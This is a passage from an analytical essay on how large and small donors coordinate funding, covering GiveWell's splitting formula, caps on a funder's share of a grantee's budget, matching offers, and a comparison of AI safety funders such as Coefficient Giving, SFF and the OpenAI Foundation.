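A reader, Jamie Cassidy, called leaving such gaps open a "terrible waste" and suggested funding all of X and half of the rest of Y, for a total of $56.85 million. Karnofsky replied that individuals should eventually cover half of the whole set, including the must-fund gaps. He also expected little loss of value, arguing that Good Ventures would spend the remaining money later. Another $10 million must-fund gap would have raised the grant by $5 million under GiveWell's formula and by $10 million under Cassidy's.

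Karnofsky's second argument is weaker if the best chance to help will soon pass. In 2025, Coefficient Giving described a narrow window in which philanthropy could have an outsized effect on AI risks. A funder who believes this should be more reluctant to leave a gap open in the hope of attracting other donors.

GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the formula in 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, instead compared gifts to the top charities with the "last dollar" Good Ventures would eventually give away. He imagined four independent ways that dollar might do five times as much good as a gift to the top charities, one being that reducing risks from AI or pandemics might come to need billions of dollars. He gave each a 10 percent chance, so the probability of at least one coming true was 34 percent, which is high enough for the last dollar to do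 more good on average.

Karnofsky held this view with low confidence and did not want to cut support for the charities suddenly, so he recommended $50 million, similar to the year before. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) gives the order in which Good Ventures was expected to allocate the money. Each of the seven top charities would first get $2.5 million, to encourage other organizations to try to meet GiveWell's standards, and most of the rest would go to the highest-ranked remaining funding gaps.

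When Good Ventures' budget for a group of charities is fixed, a small donor's gift no longer reduces the total Good Ventures gives the group, but it can still change which charity gets the money. Before ranking the charities' funding gaps, GiveWell reduced each gap by the gifts it expected that charity to receive, so a predictable gift to one charity could free Good Ventures' money for another.

Open Philanthropy later committed $300 million for 2023-2025 to programs that GiveWell recommends. *Open Philanthropy's 2023-2025 funding of $300 million* warns that some good programs would go unfunded unless other donors gave more.

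Karnofsky still favored splitting for the hardest coordination problems. But he regretted that when he worked on this topic in 2016, he spent most of his time on coordination and too little on the value of the last dollar. AI safety funders could make the same mistake, since the best sharing rule depends heavily on how they would otherwise use the money.

### Arguments over the fair share

In *GiveWell*, part of a blog series on these decisions, Hoffman interprets splitting as a way to protect Good Ventures' bargaining power. Good Ventures and the other donors agree that the top charities deserve funding but disagree about what to fund next. If Good Ventures promises to fill every gap, the others can move their money to their own second choices. Hoffman accepts that this could happen but objects to assuming it will. He suggests Good Ventures could try a more cooperative policy, survey the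 other donors, and watch whether they stop giving.

This is a reasonable experiment, but a short trial could be misleading. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told Karnofsky in 2016 that donors might take a couple of years to realize that their gifts made no difference. If they left only after that, the first year's results would overstate how well the policy worked, and the donors might be hard to win back.

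Hoffman also argues that 50 percent is too low a share for Good Ventures. Good Ventures had about $10 billion to give away, or about $500 million a year at GiveWell's 5 percent rate, while other donors gave about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015. In proportion to these annual amounts, Good Ventures' fair share would be about 93 percent. Hoffman expected the figure to fall but to stay well above 80 percent.

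Wei Dai's *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* includes Karnofsky's reply. Karnofsky expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures filled every gap. Basing the share on current giving would also have created the bad incentives that splitting was meant to avoid, since donors could lower their share by giving less. He thought 50 percent was within the range of a fair long-run share.

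Hoffman's calculation also compares Good Ventures' budget for all causes with what other donors gave to a few charities. A fairer comparison would use those donors' whole charitable budgets, which Hoffman suggests finding by survey. If those budgets totaled $400 million a year, for example, Good Ventures' share would be 56 percent.

An equal split between Coefficient Giving and other AI safety funders would have been difficult in 2025. Manifund's figures imply that the others gave about $166 million of the $566 million total, and half would have been $283 million. For 2026, Manifund expects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $850 million from the others, which is much closer to equal. These figures are rough because of the double counting, but they suggest that a funder using a fixed share should review it as the field changes. Basing the share on what others can afford, instead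 of what they gave, could avoid rewarding donors who hold back.

Wei Dai adds that if large donors filled the gaps at well-known charities, small donors would have more reason to look for new ones. One commenter replied that new charities already had several sources of grants. Another said that leaving small donors part of a good funding gap does more good if most of them would otherwise switch to much less effective charities. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was supporting technical AI safety work before Coefficient Giving expanded its own grants in that area. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it acted slowly there.

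In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman concludes that Good Ventures should fully fund the top charities if they are its best option, and otherwise stop funding them. This would follow if every dollar a charity received did the same amount of good. But if each additional dollar does less good than the last, filling only the most valuable part of a gap can be the best choice, even with no other donors.

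Hoffman's concern about attention is more persuasive. He knew of several cases of people hesitating to investigate a charity for fear of intruding on Open Philanthropy's work. He proposed that Open Philanthropy publish lists of the investigations it had planned, started and abandoned. Similar lists could show AI safety funders which routes nobody is examining, without requiring them to promise money to anyone.

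### Gaps that carry over to the next year

Splitting a funding gap avoids funging completely only if each year's gap doesn't depend on earlier years' gifts. In 2014, GiveWell acknowledged that a gift one year might lead Good Ventures to give the charity less the next, but thought the connection was indirect and rough. A long-time GiveWell donor went further and said that all donations are eventually fungible.

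A large funder that pays a fixed share of the remaining gap each year can end up offsetting most of a small donor's gift. Suppose the share is half, and any unmet need carries over in full. If a small donor gives an extra $1 million, next year's gap is $1 million smaller, so the large funder gives $500,000 less. The gap after that is $500,000 smaller, so it gives $250,000 less, and so on. After three years, the large funder has given $875,000 less in total, and the small donor has added only $125,000 to the charity's funding.

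In practice, some unmet needs lapse because the opportunity passes. If a fraction d of the unfilled gap lapses each year, each dollar from a small donor eventually adds 2d/(1 + d) dollars. That is 18 cents if a tenth lapses each year, 40 cents if a quarter does, and 67 cents if half does. When needs lapse quickly, the small donor's gift adds more, but leaving half the gap open also does more permanent damage.

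A large funder could avoid this kind of funging by paying half of each year's new needs and ignoring those left over from earlier years. But some of those older needs might then stay unmet, even when they were the most urgent. The funder could instead track past gifts and add money to offset the cuts those gifts would otherwise cause.

Some funding needs in AI safety are probably more urgent than others. A research group that can't hire this year loses a year of work, and a policy group may miss its chance to influence a law, while a plan for a more secure data center might be able to wait. Funding an organization early can also widen its gap the next year, because if it hires more people, it has more salaries to pay. A small donor's gift could then lead the large funder to give more in later years, not less.

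### Ali's assessment and a mixed rule

GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* reports that Ali had not come across splitting before but considered it defensible. Splitting doesn't require talking to every donor, lets the large funder move first, and gives the others a concrete amount to raise. He thought matching was less suitable, partly because it would tie Good Ventures' grants to choices it might not agree with. He said that economists who design such rules have mostly studied how to get people to reveal private information, and that he knew of no work on GiveWell's exact problem.

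Ali also described a "1/n rule", in which each of n people working toward a goal does an equal share when they can't coordinate. The rule requires no communication, but it suits AI safety poorly. With ten funders, Coefficient Giving would cover only a tenth of every gap, and the smaller funders could not afford the rest.

The conversation also covered a compromise between splitting and funging. Good Ventures would pay 50 percent of each charity's gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of what was left. It could pay half of the remainder, or just enough to bring the amount filled to 80 percent of the original gap.

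The two versions give small donors different incentives. Suppose the gap is $10 million and the large funder first pays $5 million. If small donors give $2 million and the large funder then pays half of the remaining $3 million, the charity gets $8.5 million. Another $1 million from small donors would raise the total to $9 million, so half of the extra gift would count. With the 80 percent version, the charity gets $8 million whether small donors give nothing or $3 million, and gifts beyond $3 million count in full. The first version is therefore better when small donors are unlikely to reach that threshold.

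### What the rules do when routes are complementary

These rules treat each gap separately, which can go badly wrong if the routes are complements. Suppose alignment research and security each have a $10 million gap, and the level of safety is the lower of the two amounts raised. Small donors give $5 million to alignment and nothing to security. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, with alignment first and security second.

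| Large funder's rule | Large funder's grants | Total for each route | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | 5 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| Matching gifts to the same route | 5 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| Matching gifts to the other route | 0 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Splitting each gap | 5 and 5 | 10 and 5 | 5 |
| Splitting, with security as must-fund | 5 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| Fixed $10 million, used to balance the routes | 2.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 |

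Ordinary matching does worst, because it doubles the money for the route small donors like and gives nothing to the other. Splitting leaves security half-funded, so half the money for alignment achieves nothing. Matching across the routes achieves the same safety as splitting but costs the large funder half as much.

If the large funder treats security as must-fund, it doubles the level of safety to 10 by spending another $5 million. This costs it as much as funging and reaches the same level, but it preserves the small donors' incentive to give to alignment. If they gave $1 million less, the level would fall to 9, while under funging it would stay at 10.

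The case for a must-fund exception is weaker when complementarity is milder. If the level of safety is the square root of the product of the two totals, splitting gives 7.1 and balancing the routes with the same $10 million gives 7.5, a gain of 6 percent, compared with 50 percent under the weakest-link rule. Even without complementarity, an exception can make sense for a new organization that needs a minimum amount to start work.

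A funder also has to use the exception sparingly. If it regards every route as necessary and puts every gap in the must-fund group, X equals Y in GiveWell's formula, so it promises to fill every gap and small donors have no reason to give. The funder could limit the exception to the part of a route that lags behind the others, but it would then need to know how far each route has progressed, which is much harder to measure than the number of mosquito nets a charity could buy.

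A large funder can avoid the open-ended promise by balancing the routes with a fixed budget. If small donors give either route an extra $1 million, the level rises by half a unit, because the large funder can shift its own money to keep the routes equal. The donors lose some control over which route benefits, but the large funder doesn't withdraw any money from AI safety in response.

To do this, the large funder has to know what others have given before it commits all of its money. It could adapt the mixed rule by giving $2.5 million to each route at first and holding back the other $5 million. Once small donors had given their $5 million to alignment, it would put the rest into security, and both routes would reach $7.5 million.

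## Limits on one funder's share of an organization's budget

In that last example, the large funder pays for all of the security work. Many funders and grantees try to avoid this, and some set a *share cap*, a limit on the fraction of an organization's budget that one funder will provide or that the organization will accept from one funder. A share cap limits a funder's part of what the organization actually raises, whereas splitting fixes its part of a funding gap in advance. Open Philanthropy never had a rule against providing more than 50 percent of an organization's budget, though donors have often believed it did.

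### GiveWell's cap on Good Ventures

GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) proposes limiting Good Ventures' share of GiveWell's core budget by raising about 80 percent of that budget from other donors. The core budget was what GiveWell would need to keep running if the two organizations stopped working together. Good Ventures could still pay in full for other costs, such as consultants on particular causes, through earmarked grants.

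One reason to limit Good Ventures' share of GiveWell's budget was that GiveWell could not risk a serious disagreement with Good Ventures if losing its support would mean large cuts. The other was that raising money from individuals gave GiveWell a reason to keep serving them. A reader suggested that Good Ventures instead guarantee GiveWell a few years of funding after any split. GiveWell replied that this would partly solve the first problem but not the second, and would cost Good Ventures much more.

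Two weeks later, GiveWell (2013) published the figures. Good Ventures was expected to provide $240,000 of a core budget of about $1.2 million, plus about $100,000 for specialized research. That left GiveWell about $350,000 short. GiveWell said that Good Ventures might give more if nobody else closed the gap, but that GiveWell might also slow its hiring. The cap was therefore not firm, and a donor who read this had some reason to wait and see whether Good Ventures would pay.

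By August 2015, the Open Philanthropy Project, then still part of GiveWell, accounted for about half of GiveWell's operating expenses. *Change in our Fundraising Policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (Hassenfeld 2015) announced that GiveWell would keep the 20 percent cap on Good Ventures' share of the costs of its top charities work, but would let Good Ventures pay up to 50 percent of the project's costs. Good Ventures could therefore cover up to about 35 percent of GiveWell's total operating expenses. The 50 percent limit applied to the project's own running costs, not to its grantees' budgets, but it may have contributed to the later belief in a general rule.

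The 20 percent cap on support for GiveWell's operations was still in place in December 2025, when GiveWell (2017) last updated its account of its relationship with Coefficient Giving. The two organizations have other ties. Cari Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $1 billion through GiveWell to other charities, which the cap does not cover.

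### What Open Philanthropy did with its grantees

Karnofsky addressed the supposed 50 percent rule in an interview published on August 26, 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. He called it "just a nervousness thing". Open Philanthropy provided more than half the budget of many effective altruism organizations, and sometimes 95 percent. (80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its own largest funder.)

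Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy sometimes calculated a fair share instead. It estimated how much money might be available for an organization from all funders concerned with the long-term future, and paid in proportion to how much of that money it controlled. Its share was often closer to two thirds than to half, though he thought it might fall considerably as other funders grew.

Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety organizations' budgets also varied. In 2017, it aimed to provide about half of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's annual budget. GovAI, which researches AI governance, reports that most of its funding so far has come from Open Philanthropy. GovAI doesn't currently accept money from for-profit organizations, or any donation it thinks might compromise its work.

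Coefficient Giving still caps its share of grantees' budgets in at least some programs. Melanie Basnak, who makes its grants to organizations that promote effective giving and careers, says it often does this to encourage other donors. The ideal share is around 50 percent, but the actual share for many newer grantees is 70 to 100 percent. *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* describes a similar pattern, with one to three very large donors often providing at least 95 percent of an organization's budget.

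Grantees also set limits. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. So even if a funder relaxes its own cap when a line of work falls behind, a grantee may decline the extra money.

A fund outside AI safety has a firmer limit. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) describes a $50 million fund for local nonprofits, such as legal aid groups and newsrooms, mostly with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. Kindora (2026), a brief for grant seekers, reports that grants can be up to 10 percent of an applicant's annual operating budget. The largest grants to organizations in that budget range would therefore be between $50,000 and $1 million.

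### What a cap protects

A grantee that depends on one funder may avoid disagreeing with it. Lewars, who advises major donors, has been in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Karnofsky also worried about this, because a grantee afraid to annoy its funder can't have a good working relationship with it. In AI safety, the funder might also lose candid advice about which routes are falling behind.

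The danger to an organization's survival depends on who could replace its main funder. Lewars argues that often no other funder could take over as the majority funder, and cites the damage done when the FTX Foundation collapsed. Having several donors helps less if they can all lose money at once. In 2023, EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, attributed part of a fall in its donations to weak cryptocurrency and technology stocks. An AI safety group funded equally by two people with fortunes in AI companies might lose funding from both at once, even though neither donor's share exceeds a 50 percent cap.

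Limiting a funder's share may not be enough in policy work, where the source of the money matters. Coefficient Giving says that some conservative groups may not be a good fit for Good Ventures funding. If any grant from Good Ventures would hurt such a group's credibility, the right limit on Good Ventures' share of that group's budget is zero rather than 50 percent.

### The match implied by a cap

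Suppose a funder will provide at most a fraction s of an organization's budget, and other donors give O in total. If the funder gives G, the cap requires G ≤ s(G + O), so

G ≤ sO/(1 − s)

If a funder caps its share of an organization's budget at s, each dollar from other donors lets it give up to s/(1 − s) more dollars. If a funder at its cap left, other donors would have to increase their giving by the same ratio to replace it.

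| Cap on the funder's share | Extra funding allowed per outside dollar | Increase in other giving needed if the funder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | 25% |
| 50% | $1 | 100% |
| Two thirds | $2 | 200% |
| 95% | $19 | 1,900% |

A looser cap gives outside donors a higher match but leaves the organization more dependent on one funder. A 50 percent cap corresponds to what Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match, in which $1 from another funder unlocks about $1 from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors.

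The implied match exists only when the cap *binds*, meaning that the funder would give more without it. Suppose a funder wants to fill a $10 million gap but has a 50 percent cap. If other donors give $3 million in total, the funder can give only $3 million, and if they give $4 million, it can give $4 million. Once they give $5 million, the funder's matching $5 million fills the gap. If they give $6 million, the funder needs to give only $4 million. The cap works like matching until outside donors have covered half the gap, and like funging after that.

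An organization's current mix of funding doesn't show how its main funder would respond to an outside donation. If Open Philanthropy provides 95 percent of a budget, an outside donor shouldn't expect the next dollar to bring in another $19 from Open Philanthropy. It may have no cap on its share, and may reduce its grant instead.

### Why the real multiplier is smaller

Karnofsky thought outside donors got some multiplier, but less than one to one. He didn't give a calculation, but the lack of a firm 50 percent rule is enough to explain why it would be lower. Suppose a funder has a 60 percent chance of holding to a binding 50 percent cap, and a 40 percent chance of making a grant that doesn't depend on what others give. An outside dollar then brings in an average of 60 cents more from the funder. If the funder would instead cut its grant dollar for dollar in the second case, the average falls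 to 20 cents.

The fair-share calculation weakens the match further. If Open Philanthropy controls two thirds of the money available for an organization and pays two thirds of a $9 million budget, it gives $6 million whether other donors give $2 million or $3 million. This is splitting, so an extra dollar from other donors doesn't increase Open Philanthropy's grant. Under a two-thirds share cap, it could give only $4 million if other donors gave $2 million.

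If the funder's safety budget is fixed, any money that an outside gift unlocks comes out of the funder's other grants. If those grants would have done 70 percent as much good per dollar, an unlocked $1 million adds only as much good as $300,000 given directly to the organization. A donor who counts the full $1 million therefore overestimates the gift's effect.

### The 2023 match for EA Funds

In 2023, Open Philanthropy made an explicit offer of this kind to two funds run by EA Funds. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, and the EA Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had provided a substantial part of both funds' budgets in the previous year and covered all of EA Funds' operating costs. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy.

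Open Philanthropy and EA Funds wanted more distance between them, so the chairs agreed to step down. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a promise to give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund, over six months. It would not match funders who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who appeared to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Matching such funders might have made EA Funds more dependent on existing major donors.

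Under a two-to-one match, the funder provides two thirds of the matched money. Unlike a cap on the funder's share, a match also commits the funder to paying that share until the match reaches its limit.

By December 21, 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had used its full $3.5 million match, which required raising $1.75 million from other donors in about four months. Based on recent donations, EA Funds had expected it to raise only about $720,000 in six months. The Infrastructure Fund raised about $1 million in qualifying donations, compared with a forecast of about $400,000, so it received roughly $2 million of the $3.5 million on offer.

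Both funds did much better than forecast, but the match is not the only possible reason. EA Funds also appealed publicly for money, and the offer ran through December, when donors tend to be generous. Open Philanthropy said it would probably have spent the matching money on other grants for the long-term future, so the match may have changed where its money went more than how much it gave. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records about $5 million in grants that December for the two funds and their operating costs, but doesn't show how much was for the match.

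Intermediaries like these can also make a grantee look more independent than it is. Suppose a research group gets half of its budget from Open Philanthropy and another 30 percent from a fund that gets two thirds of its money from Open Philanthropy. The group seems to be within a 50 percent cap, but 70 percent of its money originally comes from Open Philanthropy. The fund's managers may well make different decisions than Open Philanthropy would, which gives the group some independence. But if Open Philanthropy left the field, the group could lose both grants.

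### What a cap costs when routes are complementary

A cap on one funder's share of a budget restricts organizations with the fewest other donors the most. If one of them is responsible for a necessary line of work, the cap can hold back the whole field.

Suppose organization A works on one route and organization B on another. Outside donors give $10 million to A and $2 million to B, and a large funder has $20 million. The level of safety is the lower of the two totals. Without a cap, the large funder can give $6 million to A and $14 million to B, which brings both to $16 million. With a 50 percent cap on its share of each budget, it can give B only $2 million. B's total is then $4 million, and giving money to A does not raise the level of safety.

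| Cap on the large funder's share | Most it can usefully give B ($ million) | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 |
| 87.5% | 14 | 16 |
| No cap | 14 | 16 |

Even a strict limit at the two-thirds share that Karnofsky described would leave the level far below 16, because the funder would have to provide seven eighths of B's budget to balance the routes.

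The loss is smaller when complementarity is weaker. If the level of safety is the square root of A times B, the 50 percent cap reduces it from 16 to about 8.9, a loss of 44 percent instead of 75 percent. If the benefits simply add up, the total falls from 32 to 24, a loss of 25 percent, because the cap prevents the funder from spending its last $8 million. A real funder could spend that money on other organizations, so the loss would probably be smaller.

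The cap also changes which outside gifts matter. Without it, the large funder can rebalance its grants, so another $1 million for either route raises the level by half a unit. With the 50 percent cap, another $1 million for B raises the level by two units, while another $1 million for A does not raise it. Outside donors could raise the level from 4 to 12 by dividing their existing $12 million evenly between the routes. They would need to know the cap and the totals, and be willing to fund B.

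Supporting a second organization on route B wouldn't help by itself. Under the cap, the large funder can give nothing to an organization with no other donors, and splitting B's existing $2 million of outside money between two organizations wouldn't change the total it can give. The large funder can therefore help start new organizations only if the cap has an exception for them.

### Exceptions for the route that is behind

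A funder could lift its cap for an organization that is limiting progress on the other routes. The usual worry is that the funder may later leave, in which case B's budget in the example would fall from $16 million to $2 million. Under the 50 percent cap, it would fall from $4 million to the same $2 million, and B would have achieved less in the meantime. The risk of the funder leaving justifies keeping B small only if the collapse itself would do harm, for instance by driving experienced staff out of the field, or if the large grant would discourage other donors.

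A funder's promise of notice or a final grant could reduce the damage from a collapse. GiveWell rejected this option partly because it wanted to stay accountable to the individual donors it served. That objection is weaker for an organization that secures data centers, because its purpose isn't to advise donors. Such an organization would still need to be free to disagree with its funder, so the guarantee would have to be hard to withdraw over a disagreement.

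Exceptions also limit what the funder can support later. Basnak says it would be irresponsible for Coefficient Giving to be the sole or nearly sole funder of most organizations in that portfolio. As grantees grow, renewing their grants takes up more of the budget and leaves less for new grants. This is a good reason to keep exceptions rare, but not to refuse one when a necessary route has few other donors.

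For policy organizations, an exception to the limit may do more harm than good. If a large grant from Good Ventures would make lawmakers distrust a conservative group, that group needs a different donor, even if Good Ventures is willing to fund its entire budget.

### Caps that tighten over time

A funder could instead start with a high share and lower it on a schedule. Suppose B needs $16 million every year, and its outside donations grow from $2 million in the first year to $4 million, $6 million and $8 million in the next three. The large funder's share can then fall from 87.5 percent to 75, 62.5 and 50 percent without any cut to B's budget.

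If outside donations stay at $2 million, the same schedule would cut B's budget to $8 million in the second year, about $5.3 million in the third and $4 million in the fourth. The funder could instead lower its share only as new donors appear, but then B would have less reason to look for them, and donors would have less reason to step in. A fixed schedule puts more pressure on B and other donors, but it risks shrinking necessary work because B's fundraising failed.

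It seems better to tie the schedule to something other than the amount B raises. For example, a funder could lower its share when several new foundations enter the field, whether or not they give to B. This would be closer to Karnofsky's fair-share calculation and wouldn't punish B for working on an unpopular problem. It would still fail if the new foundations all preferred A.

### Finding donors for the neglected route

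The large funder can also look for new donors itself. In 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security, and it invited others planning to give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money the organization directed across all causes from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025.

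Coefficient Giving says the AI safety grants it can recommend to these donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Its interest in attracting donors is again a reason for caution, but share caps could produce such a difference. In the example with a 50 percent cap, an outside donor's next $1 million for B raises the level of safety by two units, while the large funder's next $1 million can't raise it.

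A partial grant can mislead these donors, because they may think the large funder saw little value in the rest of the budget. Basnak says this would be a mistake for effective giving organizations. Coefficient Giving judges them on their full projected expenses, so it considers the whole budget worth funding even when it pays for only part. A funder with a share cap could prevent the misunderstanding by stating how much more it would have given without the cap.

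Fundraising also takes time away from the work. In 2013, GiveWell expected most of its fundraising time to come from its two co-executive directors. A foundation that already knows many donors can probably raise money for a small security group in less time than the group's own researchers can.

New donors found this way make a grantee less dependent on Good Ventures' money, but not necessarily on Coefficient Giving's judgment. If they all follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the organization could still lose most of its funding because of one bad assessment. Donors who do their own research or use a different adviser protect better against that risk.

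## Which AI safety funders pay for which work

Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest AI safety funder, but the others' giving is growing faster. By Manifund's figures, it accounted for about 72 percent of the listed funders' giving in 2025 and will account for about 54 percent in 2026. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Focus within AI safety |
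|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Technical research, security, policy, training |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | est. 250 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | est. 60 | target 200 | Advice to major donors; US policy, hardware controls, digital minds |
| Macroscopic | 30 | up to 100 | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
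| Astralis Foundation | unknown | target 100 | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Extinction risk, including ways to restrict AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | est. 45 | Joint grant round, partly paid for by others in this table |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | est. 15 | est. 40 | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | est. 20 | Academic research |
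| Four smaller funds | 7 | est. 33 | Mostly individuals and new projects |

### How reliable the totals are

Coefficient Giving's $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, one of which ($85 million) belongs to a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving itself reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organizations), up from $168 million in 2024. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

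The public lists lag far behind these commitments. In autumn 2026 they showed about $287 million for the year and left out three grants that Coefficient Giving had announced elsewhere: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. All three pay for technical work, so a smaller funder who relied on the lists would have greatly underestimated the funding for it.

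The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, could eventually outspend everyone else in the table. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports it gave away about $41 million in 2025. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations that December, so Manifund seems right to count the foundation's AI safety giving for 2025 as zero.

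The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 figure is harder to check. In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes AI's effects on young people as well as catastrophic risks. By November 1, the foundation had not published a list of those grants. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, but those totals cover all its programs. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million in grants for health datasets alone.

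Some of the other 2026 figures are targets. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Astralis planned to raise about $100 million in 2026 but aimed to grant that much in 2027. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers animal welfare and support for democracy.

Suppose that in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pays out only $130 million for AI safety, Longview repeats its 2025 total, Astralis grants only the $60 million it had raised by August, and AISTOF gives $25 million, the estimate in Manifund's grant database. The total from funders other than Coefficient Giving then falls from about $850 million to about $540 million, and Coefficient Giving's share rises from 54 to 65 percent.

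The funders in the table are also less financially independent of each other than they appear. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is funding $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is funding the rest. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funds, a three-year grant of $25.6 million.

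### How the funders differ

Coefficient Giving funds the widest range of approaches. Schmidt Sciences mostly funds university research. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is unusual in supporting work on how advanced AI systems might cooperate with one another. In 2025, Longview's AI team backed US policy advocacy and computer-chip features that could help enforce rules on AI.

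Funders can also support one kind of governance work while neglecting another that it depends on. Some advocates estimate that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and argue that the ratio should be reversed, because a policy proposal achieves little until somebody drafts a bill and persuades legislators to pass it. They suspect that grantmakers, most of whom have research backgrounds, are more comfortable judging research. If proposals and advocacy are complements, grant records could show plenty of money for "governance" even when one of them is underfunded. But the estimate doesn't establish the best ratio, and three researchers per advocate might be reasonable while nobody is sure which laws would help.

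Region matters most in policy work. Astralis, which has UK and Swedish branches, concentrates on Europe and on international cooperation in Asia, including China. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It therefore suits a group that wants to criticize AI companies, or a European group that doesn't want to depend on American money.

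Legal form creates other gaps. In the United States, most charities can do only limited lobbying, while organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can do much more. Donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations, and many foundations avoid them. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 partly because its host organization made it difficult to give grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

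Grant sizes vary widely between funders. Coefficient Giving's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million have come since the start of 2026. BlueDot's "rapid grants" average about $3,000, and its grants for people changing careers average about $59,000. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

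Large funders sometimes decide faster than small ones. BlueDot decides on rapid grants in 5 days on average and on career grants in 12. The Transformative AI Fund aims for six to eight weeks. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for the mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, though applicants to its open calls may wait up to three months. Schmidt Sciences had planned to choose the winners of two AI safety calls by the summer of 2026 but had announced none by November.

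### Division of labor, preferences and restrictions

Grant records can't establish why funders specialize. The funders' own statements suggest that the division by grant size is partly planned, while the division by route and politics results more from preferences and restrictions.

Small grants for careers are the clearest case of funders planning who pays for what. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career development program to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it, and now sends applicants there. BlueDot offers to introduce new projects to larger funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview, so a project can start with a few thousand dollars from BlueDot and later seek millions elsewhere. The arrangement saves a large foundation's staff from spending time on $3,000 grants.

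Coefficient Giving also recommends promising grants that do not suit Good Ventures to other donors it advises, but they decline most of these recommendations. Nobody has promised to pay for whatever is left over, though one would expect such a promise in a fully planned division of labor.

Restrictions explain some choices better than planning or taste. A European policy group may refuse money from an American funder that admires its work, because lawmakers would trust the group less if it accepted. Schmidt Sciences' preference for universities looks more like taste, since other funders support similar research at independent nonprofits. Tallinn's interest in restricting AI reflects a view about which work would reduce the danger most. New evidence might change that view, but it would not solve the European group's problem with lawmakers.

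### Gaps that opened

The most sudden funding gap came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Foundation collapsed. The foundation had committed more than $100 million that year across several causes, including AI safety. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it. Few other funders could have replaced much of the money. SFF organized $33 million in grants in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund was giving $5 million to $6 million a year.

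The gap left by the Long-Term Future Fund's own decline opened more slowly and was less visible. The fund had been making between 100 and 200 grants a year, but public records show only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. BlueDot did not start making grants on a large scale until 2026, when it gave about $9 million in ten months, so small applicants had less funding available in 2025. Much of BlueDot's money also goes to people entering the field, so it may not replace a grant that would have paid an independent researcher for a year.

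#### Technical safety

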